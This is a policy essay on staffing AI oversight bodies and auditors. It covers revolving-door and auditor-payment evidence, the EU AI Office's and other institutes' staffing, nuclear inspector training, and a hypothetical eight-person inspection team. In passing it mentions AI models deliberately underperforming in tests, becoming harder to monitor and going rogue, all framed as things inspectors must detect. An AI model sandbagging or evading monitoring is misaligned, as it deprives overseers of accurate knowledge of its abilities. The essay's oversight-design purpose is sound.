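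Patent examiners, by contrast, granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, examined over a million decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office and found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to these future employers. An examiner who would normally approve 60 out of 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 from a future employer.

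Firms might have hired examiners who already liked their kind of work, so the researchers looked for other signs of favouritism. Examiners granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They were also more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited those granted to future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that examiners let weaker inventions through. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners probably did not pick the easy ones. The findings come from a working paper without formal peer review, but several independent checks support them.

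The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. deHaan and colleagues measured how tough a lawyer was in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Someone could be strict with almost everybody and still do a favour for one prospective employer. The SEC study also covers only cases in which the agency had filed charges, so it would not capture a lawyer quietly dropping an investigation to please a law firm.

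Trial lawyers' work is also more visible than patent examiners'. Trial lawyers face the opposing firm in public, and winning a large penalty demonstrates their skill, while examiners make many small decisions that few people notice. Supervisors have to approve those decisions, but they are busy and earn credit for output, so they mostly approve them without much scrutiny.

The prospect of a job with a developer could make an AI evaluator's work better or worse. Finding a dangerous ability that the developer missed would impress any future employer, so ambition might improve the most visible part of the work. It might also make the evaluator more lenient where few people would notice, such as when deciding whether to follow up an odd transcript on the last afternoon of a visit, much as a patent examiner might grant a doubtful patent. The evaluator's best-paid options are at a handful of developers,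 all of which the agency inspects. Two people should therefore decide which leads to drop, and the second needs time to read the evidence.

Research on other agencies supports no general conclusion about the revolving door. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the evidence on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that findings differ between agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise studies which found that credit-rating analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined. One study also found that these analysts were more accurate overall, so a ban on such moves could reduce favouritism but also lose good people.

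deHaan and colleagues also looked at SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and, in a smaller sample, found no systematic difference between them and other SEC lawyers. This is mildly encouraging for an agency that wants to hire from AI companies. But these lawyers had worked for firms that defend companies, while many AI researchers would arrive with shares in a company they were supposed to inspect.

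### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors can have a conflict of interest even if they don't plan to change jobs, because the company they inspect is their customer. The best evidence on whether this affects their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must commission a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the ordinary audit system, and the rest were put under a reformed one.

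| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | A 20 per cent chance that engineers from a technical college would repeat the readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 6 per cent |

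The ordinary price was too low to cover proper measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them. In the second year, the researchers linked pay under the reformed system to accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The reforms also reduced the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

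The auditors in the experiment were already qualified. Each team of four had to hold degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one. An AI regulator could hire or certify excellent people and still get false reports if companies could choose and pay the most accommodating auditors.

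Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat measurements could simply enrich a dishonest auditor. Repeat measurements would achieve less if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

Some of the package would be hard to copy in AI. Random assignment works best with many auditors, and a draw among three or four organisations would soon send the same people back to the same company. Repeat measurements also need a right answer. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from a factory chimney, but METR obtained three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of tests. Paying auditors for agreeing with one another might discourage a team that had found something the others missed. Repeat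 checks would work better for facts that leave a record, such as whether a model went into use before its safety test.

Paying auditors centrally looks easier. Brundage and colleagues suggest sources of money including insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by the regulator. If the United States needed 300 auditors at a total cost of $400,000 each per year, the annual bill would be $120 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion that Stein and colleagues gave as the size of the American AI industry in 2024. A levy could therefore fund salaries that compete with METR's, and no company could cut off the money because it disliked a report.

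### The comparison with credit ratings

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, doubts that private verifiers can stay honest. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom for governments to license independent verification organisations. AI developers that opted in and obtained a certificate would gain some protection from liability.

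Scholl compares these organisations with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify the AI verifiers. But an agency that refused to give the rating a bank wanted lost business immediately, while penalties came years later and never threatened an agency's survival. Hiring better analysts would not have solved the problem, because a strict analyst would have lost the client.

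He also argues that customers may not demand strict checks. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they don't want it to burn down. A company that buys an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier, since other people would suffer much of the harm if the system failed.

This is a serious objection to any scheme in which the developer picks the auditor. Illinois will require frontier developers to commission their own audits, and Anthropic chose and pays Faculty. The Gujarat experiment supports Scholl's diagnosis but also shows that auditors can report more truthfully when someone other than the company being audited chooses and pays them.

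Scholl says random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. The second-year bonus in Duflo and colleagues' study partly answers this objection, because auditors could earn more by being accurate. They found some evidence, though not from the randomised comparison, that the bonus improved reporting further. An AI regulator could similarly give more work to auditors who uncovered serious faults that others had missed. Nonprofits and government institutes also develop many of the new testing methods, and they do not need to win clients by being cheap or lenient.

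Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong reasons to want an accurate estimate of risk, since they pay when something goes wrong. That argument works for ordinary losses, but an insurer's liability stops at the policy limit, so insurers would have less reason to pay for a thorough search for a catastrophe far larger than that.

### Shares, cooling-off periods and narrow contracts

Changing who pays the auditor would not remove an auditor's personal ties. Suppose an auditor worked as an engineer at the imagined company until six months ago and still holds shares in it worth $2 million. If an adverse audit reduced the company's value by 5 per cent, the auditor would lose $100,000, close to a year's pay at the top of the AI Office's range.

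Brundage and colleagues would not let this engineer lead the audit, because their lead auditors could own no direct shares in the company under audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Disclosure would alert the report's readers to the conflict of interest, but the engineer would still have $100,000 at stake. A public inspectorate could reasonably be stricter and bar the engineer from inspecting that company until they no longer owned the shares. It would also have to check for shares in competitors, which might rise after an adverse finding.

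Many frontier developers are private companies, so former employees may not be able to sell their shares quickly. If the developer offered to buy the shares back, it would be negotiating over a large sum with its future inspector. An agency should therefore settle what will happen to the shares before a former employee starts work, or assign that person to other companies in the meantime. Small holdings through an index fund are a lesser problem, and existing rules for financial auditors could cover them.

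Audit firms can also depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each, so every client would exceed that level. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI. A strict limit would favour accounting and consulting firms with plenty of other work, but those firms also have other services to sell, and Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept strictly apart from consulting.

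They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. The value of these periods depends largely on what they forbid. When Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement chief, joined a large law firm, he could not personally appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise his colleagues behind the scenes. An AI evaluator who joined a developer would do more damage by telling the new employer how the agency designs its hidden tests than by contacting the agency, so the rule should cover private advice.

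A long ban would also make recruitment harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not by themselves justify restricting where officials work next, because such rules can put talented people off joining. An agency that pays a tenth of the company salary would struggle to recruit staff if it also barred them from company jobs for two years after they leave. It could instead impose a shorter ban and pay them during it, which would cost money but would probably deter fewer candidates.

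A waiting period can make engineers from AI companies less useful as recruits, because their knowledge of a company's software may be the reason for hiring them and can go out of date within a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, where a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task.

This would work well for some tasks. The engineer could show the team where the company keeps its logs, explain what an internal label means and point out which records should exist. Permanent staff could check most of this themselves. It would be much riskier to ask the engineer whether a model had deliberately underperformed, since the whole audit might depend on the answer and the lead auditor might have no way to check it.

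Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They say this can happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing would give the lead auditor a strong reason to ask for proof, but would not help them understand it. A second specialist with no ties to the company should repeat the work behind any finding that could decide the audit's outcome.

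These rules would still leave evaluators under pressure when they need a company's permission to test its next model, and only a legal right of access would remove that pressure.

### Whether recruits from other fields escape the problem

A nuclear inspector or an accountant who has never worked in AI would probably arrive without shares in an AI company or friends at one. This is an advantage in the first few years, but it might not last, because experience inspecting frontier models would make the recruit valuable to the companies that build them.

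The patent office shows how this could happen. Examiners favoured the firms that later hired them, even though most had joined straight from university and few could have built up loyalties at a law firm. After two years an examiner typically earned $75,000 to $104,000, while patent attorneys could start on as much as $160,000. The pay gap between the AI Office and a frontier company is many times larger.

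Unlike young AI specialists, recruits from other safety fields can return to their old field, which helps protect their independence. A railway inspector on a three-year secondment, with a guaranteed job at the railway regulator afterwards, would have less reason to please an AI company. But the AI agency would lose the inspector just as they became fully useful, so it would need a permanent core of staff to train each new group.

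People near the end of their careers may be even less worried about a future employer. Duflo and colleagues' report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second experiment in Gujarat. The researchers hired engineers and scientists who had recently retired from the state regulator to visit randomly chosen plants, which raised inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because any penalty was still several steps away from the inspection. An AI regulator could hire retired safety engineers, who would have experience and little to gain from leniency, but their visits would achieve little unless the agency acted on what they found.

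Some posts may also require skills that are less scarce than the salaries at AI companies suggest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Marketplace in 2024 that many AI safety jobs do not require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics, because much of the testing was writing prompts in plain text. Testing AI agents has since come to require far more engineering. But an agency could hire people from other fields to conduct interviews, check records and make follow-up visits, and spend more of its budget on the few specialists whom AI companies also want.

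## How regulators build mixed teams

Hardly anyone is an expert in all three of AI models, a particular threat and making a reluctant company comply, so regulators need teams that combine these skills. The European AI Office is still assembling such a team. The British and American institutes mostly test models and have no rules to enforce. Older regulators have had longer to work out how to divide the work, and American nuclear inspection shows how an agency can teach engineers to inspect.

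### The European AI Office

In July 2026 a Commission official said that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI safety unit, with 38 people, and the regulation and compliance unit, with 34, do most of the enforcement. The other four teams work on areas such as research, innovation and health. Transformer reported that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the two enforcement units alone needed at least 200 staff.

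The responsible commissioner told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit's first recruit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. Matthieu Delescluse, who was appointed head of the unit in December 2025, has a doctorate in neuroscience but spent his career on telecommunications policy, mobile roaming prices and EU technology funding. He had no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

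The office has also filled its other long-vacant senior post, that of Lead Scientific Adviser. Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, will support the testing and evaluation of models in that role, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A career official now manages the specialists, and a scientist advises on their methods. This can work well, since an official who has spent twenty years in Brussels knows how to get a decision through the Commission. But if the specialists disagree about a model, their manager will have to rely on one of them, or on Abate, to decide who is right.

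A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists adds technical depth by advising the office and national authorities on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists their fields as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. They serve two-year terms. A panel of that size can cover far more subjects than a 38-person unit, but advisers who meet the office occasionally cannot spend a month reading one company's logs.

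### The July 2026 recruitment call

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes the team the office wants. It calls for about 40 contract staff to join the enforcement team during 2027, depending on the EU budget. The 38 additional posts that the Commission has proposed for the office also depend on the budget, and may largely be the same jobs. If all 38 went to the two enforcement units, those units would have 110 people, a little over half of what Voss wanted.

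There are four profiles. Technology specialists evaluate models and investigate possible breaches of the law. Legal officers work on the same investigations and on the rules themselves. Operations specialists keep track of each company's correspondence and deadlines, and flag inconsistencies. Paralegals manage the case files and make a first review of the evidence. The technology profile has ten sub-profiles, which fall into four rough groups:

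| Main kind of work | Sub-profiles |
|---|---|
| Building and running AI | Machine learning; software engineering; infrastructure, such as chips and data centres |
| Testing and protecting models | AI safety; AI security |
| Understanding harms and trends | Risk areas, such as biological weapons and loss of control; sociotechnical research; foresight and quantitative analysis |
| Checking and coordinating | AI audit and compliance; technical project management |

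Technology specialists and legal officers investigate together in "multidisciplinary case teams", sometimes jointly with national authorities. Suppose a company tells the office that it tests every model before staff use it. A legal officer would word the request for records so that the company could not easily evade it. A safety specialist would judge whether the tests were meaningful, and an infrastructure specialist might compare the company's computing bills with the number of models it reported training. A paralegal would check the reply for missing pages.

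The office already has cases that need mixed teams. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. That month, three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what developers report about their computing use and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies themselves declare.

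The office requires enforcement experience mainly from its legal officers. They must have worked for at least two or three years in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on compliance monitoring, audits or investigations. They can have gained this experience by advising or representing companies or by working for an authority. For technologists, experience of supervision and enforcement and an understanding of audit systems are useful but not required.

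That is a sensible way to avoid shrinking an already small pool of technologists, but it leaves a gap because none of the four profiles centres on questioning people. A competition lawyer may have spent years on cases built from documents, and a paralegal organises evidence that someone else has obtained. The office could hire one or two experienced interviewers through the legal profile, but it would have to look for them deliberately.

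The Commission's call does not ask for experience in aviation, nuclear power or rail. A safety engineer could apply as an AI risk-area specialist or an audit specialist, but both descriptions assume knowledge of AI. Candidates may also offer a "complementary mix" of technical skills, which could help an applicant with an unusual background. The call does not indicate that the office wants someone to find out who can stop a training run at night. The Commission could easily add a line asking for experience of hazard analysis or accident investigation in another safety-critical industry.

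Contracts start at one year and can run to six in total. A technologist who stays all six years could become a very good investigator, then have to leave and take that expertise with them.

### National authorities and Article 70(3)

The AI Office shares enforcement with authorities in the member states. It supervises general-purpose models, and AI systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a recruitment tool that one firm builds on another firm's model.

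Article 70(3) of the AI Act tells member states what kind of people these authorities need. They must have enough staff permanently available, with an in-depth understanding of:

- AI technologies, data and data computing;
- the protection of personal data;
- cybersecurity;
- fundamental rights;
- risks to health and safety.

The staff must also know the relevant standards and legal requirements. The expertise requirement applies to the authority as a whole, so no single person has to know everything on the list. An authority could meet it with a machine-learning engineer, a security specialist, a data-protection lawyer and a product-safety inspector, if it had enough of them for the workload. Each member state must reassess its authorities' needs every year.

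Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act covers subject knowledge thoroughly but does not mention inspection skill, so a government could satisfy it with excellent lawyers and engineers who had never inspected an uncooperative company. Many of the authorities will have experienced inspectors anyway, because governments often give new duties to existing regulators. The article's reference to health and safety is also the Act's clearest opening for recruits from older safety fields.

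### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has more people than the AI Office but fewer powers. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Its leaders have included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

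Only about 36 per cent of the institute's staff were technical, even though its main job is testing models. The other 160 or so would have included people who do policy work, manage projects, and deal with companies and other governments. If an agency budgets only for researchers, those researchers may spend their days on contracts and meeting notes.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has far less money. It received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as in each of the previous two. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year in total, $10 million would pay for 25 people and $100 million for 250,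 with nothing left for computing time.

CAISI stretches this budget by borrowing evaluators from other agencies, who join its work through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", since the government cannot match private salaries for long. Borrowed staff bring knowledge of weapons or cyberattack that the centre could not afford to employ permanently, but each newcomer has to learn how the tests work. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director after three months, and an engineer, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

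CAISI's job advertisements suit a testing laboratory. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* would evaluate American and foreign models, run machine-learning experiments and brief officials. The basic requirements for this kind of federal post are attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Customer service is a less odd requirement here than it would be for someone who might have to confront a company, because the companies have agreed to CAISI's tests.

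| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance | About 250, including about 90 technical (August 2025) | Its own evaluators, with others on loan from federal agencies |
| How it gets access to models | Dialogue first, then legal demands | Agreement with the developer | Agreement with the developer |
| Powers it lacks | No stated power to enter offices; limited reach over tests before release | Cannot compel access, order corrections or impose fines | Cannot compel access, order corrections or impose fines |

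Even the AI Office's powers have gaps. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* does not list a right to enter a company's premises. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left it unclear how the Act could be enforced over the attack on Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The office may therefore find it hardest to investigate some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

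These differences affect whom each body should hire next. An extra investigator at CAISI would have little to do while companies can decline to answer questions. The AI Office would get much more from the same recruit because it can issue legal demands. Britain may soon need investigators too. Its October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will need more than testers if it is to work out who ignored which alarm.

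### The mix at older regulators

Regulators that examine complicated products themselves usually employ a high proportion of technical staff. Stein and colleagues estimated this share for several American regulators, then worked out how many people each would need if it oversaw an industry the size of American AI in 2024:

| What the regulator audits | Auditing staff | Technical share | Staff if scaled to AI |
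|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 70–90% | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 70–90% | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | About 40 | 40–60% | 1,250–2,000 |

The technical shares are a useful guide, but a share of 80 per cent does not mean that four-fifths of the staff are researchers. Stein and colleagues counted a job as technical if its description was that of a specialist rather than a supporting role, so an experienced aviation inspector would presumably count. The link between direct public auditing and a high technical share is also imperfect. Public bodies audit less directly in accounting and power-grid cybersecurity, yet the technical shares there are also 70 to 90 per cent, though each field has fewer than 30 public auditing staff.

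The staffing estimates are much rougher and vary tenfold depending on which industry AI is compared with. Nuclear cybersecurity has 36 people overseeing a market worth roughly half a billion dollars, or about 67 people per billion. At that ratio, AI's $25 billion market would have about 1,670. Medical devices have about 6.5 people per billion, which would give AI about 160. Some of the starting figures are also guesses. For example, to separate aviation auditors from other officials, Stein and colleagues assumed that a division's staff were spread evenly over its listed duties.

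The middle of the range is therefore roughly hundreds of people, but the estimate is not precise enough to justify budgeting for 600. The method also assumes that the need for auditors grows with an industry's sales, but a small laboratory with one very dangerous model might need more inspection than a large company selling chatbots.

Stein and colleagues also reproduce a 2019 count by Van Loo of lawyers and "monitors", the staff who check on companies. Monitors made up more than 90 per cent of the combined total at the aviation and nuclear regulators, 53 per cent at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and only 3 per cent at the Federal Trade Commission, which mostly brings legal cases. At the AI Office, the safety unit has 53 per cent of the staff in the two enforcement units. The comparison is loose, because the compliance unit is not all lawyers, but it suggests that the office currently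 looks more like a financial enforcer than an aviation inspectorate. To examine models itself, the office would need to put most of the new posts on the technical side.

### How nuclear inspectors qualify

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly recruits people who already have an engineering or scientific background, then teaches them to inspect. Chapter 1245 of its inspection manual sets out the training for reactor inspectors:

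1. At the basic level, recruits study the law, the regulator's role and its inspection procedures, and accompany qualified inspectors at plants. After this they can do limited work under supervision.
2. General training covers skills that every inspector needs, such as interviewing, communicating with plant staff and documenting a finding.
3. Technical training depends on the job. Someone who will inspect reactor operations learns how the plant's systems work and practises on control-room simulators, while others specialise in fields such as radiation protection or security.
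4. A board of experienced staff questions the candidate orally before the regulator grants full qualification.

The process can take about two years. It addresses the doubt about whether researchers can learn to deal with an evasive manager. The nuclear regulator has long assumed that technical people can learn this, but that they need supervised visits as well as courses. An AI regulator could copy the structure by having a machine-learning engineer shadow an experienced investigator, learn to take a statement and then face a board acting as a hostile legal department.

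Copying the timetable would be harder. A reactor inspector's technical training stays useful for decades, while a course on AI agents might need rewriting every few months. The AI Office's initial one-year contracts would also end halfway through a two-year programme. A shorter first qualification with frequent refreshers seems more realistic, though the office would still have to offer longer contracts to benefit from it.

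The nuclear regulator also combines two kinds of inspector. Resident inspectors work at one plant all year, usually in pairs or larger groups, and learn how it normally runs. They walk the site, read logs, watch tests and are the first to respond if something goes wrong. Specialists from regional offices, who know good practice from many plants, visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection, emergency plans or engineering design. To keep residents from becoming too comfortable, the regulator has traditionally moved them on within seven years.

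At an AI company, a resident might notice that nobody had answered the agent monitor's alarm for three nights in a row. A visiting specialist would find out whether the alarm was going off for the right reasons. Neither would probably do the other's job well, because the resident has seen few monitors from other companies and the specialist is there for only a few days.

Such a system need not be large. Placing two residents at each of six developers would take 12 people. If four specialists visited each developer four times a year for three weeks at a time, the visits would take 288 person-weeks, or about seven full-time jobs at 44 working weeks a year. The total is 19 people, plus managers and lawyers. A regulator that also tests the models would need the hundreds of people that Stein and colleagues estimate. They suggest that a single demanding test, such as having experts probe a model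 for help with chemical or biological weapons, could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month.

### A lead auditor with subcontracted specialists

Brundage and colleagues propose that private audit organisations subcontract any expertise they lack or form a consortium with other organisations. For example, an accounting firm might lead the audit while a laboratory tests the model and a security company tries to break into the servers.

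Regulators would use accreditation to show which parts of an audit each auditor is qualified to do. Auditors would hold certificates at different tiers, with endorsements for particular specialties. The details are still open, but a firm might qualify to audit governance at any developer and hold an endorsement in cybersecurity, yet need a partner for biological risks. This would be more informative than a single "AI auditor" label, which could cover both someone who reads policies and someone who trains models.

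Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would be a nonprofit whose standards needed government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want each audit report to state which of four levels of assurance it provides. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception, which they cannot yet do. Clients could then see when two audits with the same favourable conclusion rested on very different evidence.

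The main danger is that nobody is responsible for the audit as a whole. Suppose the laboratory tests the imagined company's model on Monday and finds that it can break into a hospital's network. On Thursday, the security company confirms that a filter blocks such requests. In between, engineers updated the model, and the filter no longer detects the new version's plans, which are worded differently. Both subcontractors tested carefully and reported accurately, but the lead auditor's conclusion is wrong because it combines results from two versions of the model.

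Secrecy can make this worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive information to only some of the team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That may be the only way to get the information. But a lead auditor outside that group will sign a conclusion based on evidence they have never seen.

A few rules would reduce the risk. Each subcontractor should provide a list of its assumptions, including the exact version it examined, and one named person should compare the lists before anyone writes a conclusion. The lead auditor should have access to everything that could change the result. Subcontracting is probably safer than a consortium for this particular risk, because one organisation is responsible for the whole report, whereas equal partners can blame each other's chapters.

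### A team of eight

Suppose a public regulator with the AI Office's powers has eight weeks to review the imagined company. The company wants to release its model that is good at hacking, and already lets an earlier version write code internally. The regulator can spare eight people:

| Post | Background | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Lead inspector | Senior inspector from another regulator, with a year's training in AI | Sets the scope, decides which leads to follow and signs the report |
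| First evaluator | Machine-learning researcher | Gets the model to show its full ability and repeats the company's key tests |
| Second evaluator | Machine-learning engineer who has monitored AI agents | Reads transcripts, looks for deliberate underperformance and checks the first evaluator's findings |
| Cyber specialist | Former penetration tester | Judges whether the hacking tasks resemble real attacks and examines the company's defences |
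| Biosecurity specialist | Laboratory biologist | Judges the company's tests for biological risk |
| Safety engineer | Railway signalling or nuclear safety | Maps who can release, pause or shut down a model, and where warnings get lost |
| Investigator | Fraud or accident investigation | Secures records, interviews staff and compares their accounts |
| Legal officer | Competition or product safety law | Writes binding requests and makes sure that the findings can survive a challenge |

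Counting the safety engineer, five of the eight (63 per cent) specialise in AI or in a particular threat. That share is somewhat lower than the aviation regulator's, though the lead would probably count as technical there too.

The team has 64 person-weeks. Stein and colleagues' estimates add up to between 16 and 66 person-weeks for an audit of one developer's quality management, risk management and cybersecurity. They estimate at least another 40 for one demanding model test. The eight team members therefore can't test everything themselves. They have to check how the company did its tests, repeat the few that matter most and hire an outside laboratory if one of those looks wrong.

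The inspector leads because the review has to end in findings that the regulator can enforce, and because somebody must decide every day what to leave out. A researcher in charge might spend six weeks on one interesting anomaly. An inspector, though, may steer the team towards missing forms, which are easy to prove. A machine-learning engineer who had qualified the way nuclear inspectors do would be a better choice than either, but very few exist yet.

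The lead inspector signs the report and is responsible for all of it. Each specialist signs the part that rests on their judgement, and the lead may not rewrite that part. Both evaluators must sign any finding about the model's behaviour. If they disagree, the report gives both opinions and the lead explains which one the regulator will act on. The legal officer reviews the wording but does not sign, since a lawyer's signature might suggest that the technical conclusions had legal approval.

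If the regulator swapped the second evaluator and the biologist for two more investigators, the team could question 60 people instead of 20, with each investigator doing four interviews a week for five weeks. It would be much more likely to find the engineer who warned a manager about a failed safeguard. But if the remaining evaluator suspected that the model had held back in a test, nobody else on the team could check the evaluator's work, and the company would have a dozen engineers ready to dispute it. The team would also have to trust the company's own biologist about biological risks.

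The effect on the number of faults corrected depends on what is wrong at the company. In this illustration, with invented percentages, it has 20 faults:

| Where the faults are | Number | Corrected by the original team | Corrected after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and tests | 6 | 60%, or 3.6 | 30%, or 1.8 |
| Tests for biological risk | 2 | 60%, or 1.2 | 10%, or 0.2 |
| Security and daily operations | 6 | 60%, or 3.6 | 60%, or 3.6 |
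| Decisions and records | 6 | 50%, or 3.0 | 80%, or 4.8 |
| Total | 20 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

The totals differ by only one fault, so a regulator that counted findings might hardly notice the swap. The losses are all in the model and the biological tests, where a missed fault could do the most harm. If there were ten faults in decisions and records instead of six, the team with more investigators would find slightly more faults in total.

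The regulator should change the team when it already knows what kind of failure it is looking for. If a whistleblower says that managers buried a test result, two more investigators are more useful than a biologist. The second evaluator should stay on the team before a release, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. The biologist's eight-week post is easier to divide, because two weeks may be enough to judge the company's biological tests and an investigator could take the other six.
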